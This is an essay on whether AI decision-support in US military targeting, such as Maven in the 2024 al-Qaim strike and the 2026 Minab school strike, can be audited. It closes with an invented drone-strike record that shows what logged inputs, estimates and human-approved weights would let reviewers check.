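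On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near it. Later that month, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped identify the night's targets. The US military eventually accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence.

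When the journalists asked whether AI had caused the error, the spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication" of its use in the targeting process, then said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described. The first answer is weak evidence that nobody used AI. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the US military's assessments of civilian harm and says the assessments have not covered the technology used to select targets.

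In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), the law professor Jessica Dorsey concludes from the second answer that the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That may go too far, because the spokesperson also said that no errors were found in the analysts' vetting or in the estimate of collateral damage, which suggests some record of both existed. A classified record of Maven's role may also exist elsewhere. But whoever prepared the answer could not connect the strike to the software that may have proposed it, and without that connection nobody can audit the software's role.

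By 2025, the agency that runs Maven had created a standard notice for intelligence products generated with AI, according to Airwars. The notice shows that software contributed, but not what estimates it gave or which other targets it ranked lower.

The missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 160 people, raised the same question. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame human error for the strike. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said that an AI error was possible, but hard to judge without knowing what intelligence went into the system and how it generated targets. In September, three senators asked that inspectors general be given full access to investigate reports that a targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek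 probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently confirm those reports.

Both cases involve decision-support software, not autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This change could bring more decision-support software under review before use, but it wouldn't by itself create a record of each strike.

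An audit also needs to know what the attack did, and several reports suggest that this information is getting harder to obtain:

- Congress's audit office found that CENTCOM lacked records of some alleged violations of the laws of war, as The Intercept (2024) reported.
- Current and former staff said that the Pentagon's civilian-protection mission had shrunk by about 90%, according to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026).
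- The Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a platform to hold data on civilian harm had ended, according to Oliverio.
- CENTCOM's commander conceded in 2026 that his staff had not investigated any of the incidents in Iran documented by the New York Times or human rights groups, as the Miami Herald reported.

Nobody can check whether the software's estimates were right unless someone establishes whether an attack killed soldiers or civilians. This problem is not specific to AI.

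### Is human judgement any easier to audit?

An officer's judgement is also opaque, because she seldom states how she weighs a target's importance against the chance of success. She can explain her decision afterwards, but she may misremember her reasons.

An investigator who has the same software version, inputs and random numbers can recalculate a logged score and get the same result. The investigator can then halve the target value, or remove one object from the image, and see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with an officer's past decision. ARI makes a similar point about older systems such as Patriot, whose written rules let engineers trace why a given input produced a given output. Investigators can recalculate a learned score too, but it may be much harder to explain.

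This advantage exists only if the log survives. A drone that explodes on impact destroys any data it hasn't transmitted, and one without a radio link can't transmit any. Designers could add a protected recorder, like those in airliners, or have the drone send a short transmission just before the attack. But a recorder adds weight and cost and may land in enemy territory, and an opponent can jam the transmission or use it to locate the drone.

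### A record that would permit review

Suppose a drone has destroyed a bus while searching for missile launchers. A useful record would contain entries like these:

| Item | Entry in this invented case |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The last ten seconds of video, with position and time |
| Estimates | 3% chance that the object is a launcher, 50% chance of destroying whatever the drone attacks |
| Values and weights | Launcher 100, drone 1, harm of striking a false target 0, with the name of the person who approved them |
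| Threshold and limits | Attack if the expected value is above zero; object inside the approved area |
| Version | The exact recognition software and table of values on board |
| Rejected alternatives | Hold fire, worth 0; a second look, not considered |
| Outcome | Bus destroyed, according to photographs taken the next day |

A reviewer can recalculate the expected value as 0.03 × 0.5 × 100 − 1 = +0.5 and confirm that the drone followed its rule. The record shows that the recognition software gave only a 3% chance that the object was a launcher. The drone attacked anyway because the rule assigned a high value to launchers and no penalty to mistakes. Someone who saw only the wreck would probably conclude that the software had mistaken the bus for a launcher. Retraining the software might not prevent another such attack, but requiring a minimum confidence in identification would.

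The drone should also record its decisions to hold fire. If it recorded only its attacks, a reviewer couldn't see how many similar buses it had left alone, or whether it had failed to attack launchers it should have attacked.

Even a complete record of this attack couldn't show whether the 3% estimate was well calibrated. Checking this would take hundreds of such records, and someone would have to inspect each site, often in territory the other side controls.

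The force that made the attack would usually hold the record. A digital signature could show whether anyone had altered it later, but not whether the outcome had been entered honestly. Nobody could tell from the record whether a launcher was worth 100, or whether zero was a defensible figure for the people on the bus. A court or a superior officer would learn from it who approved those figures, but would still have to judge whether the approval was reasonable.
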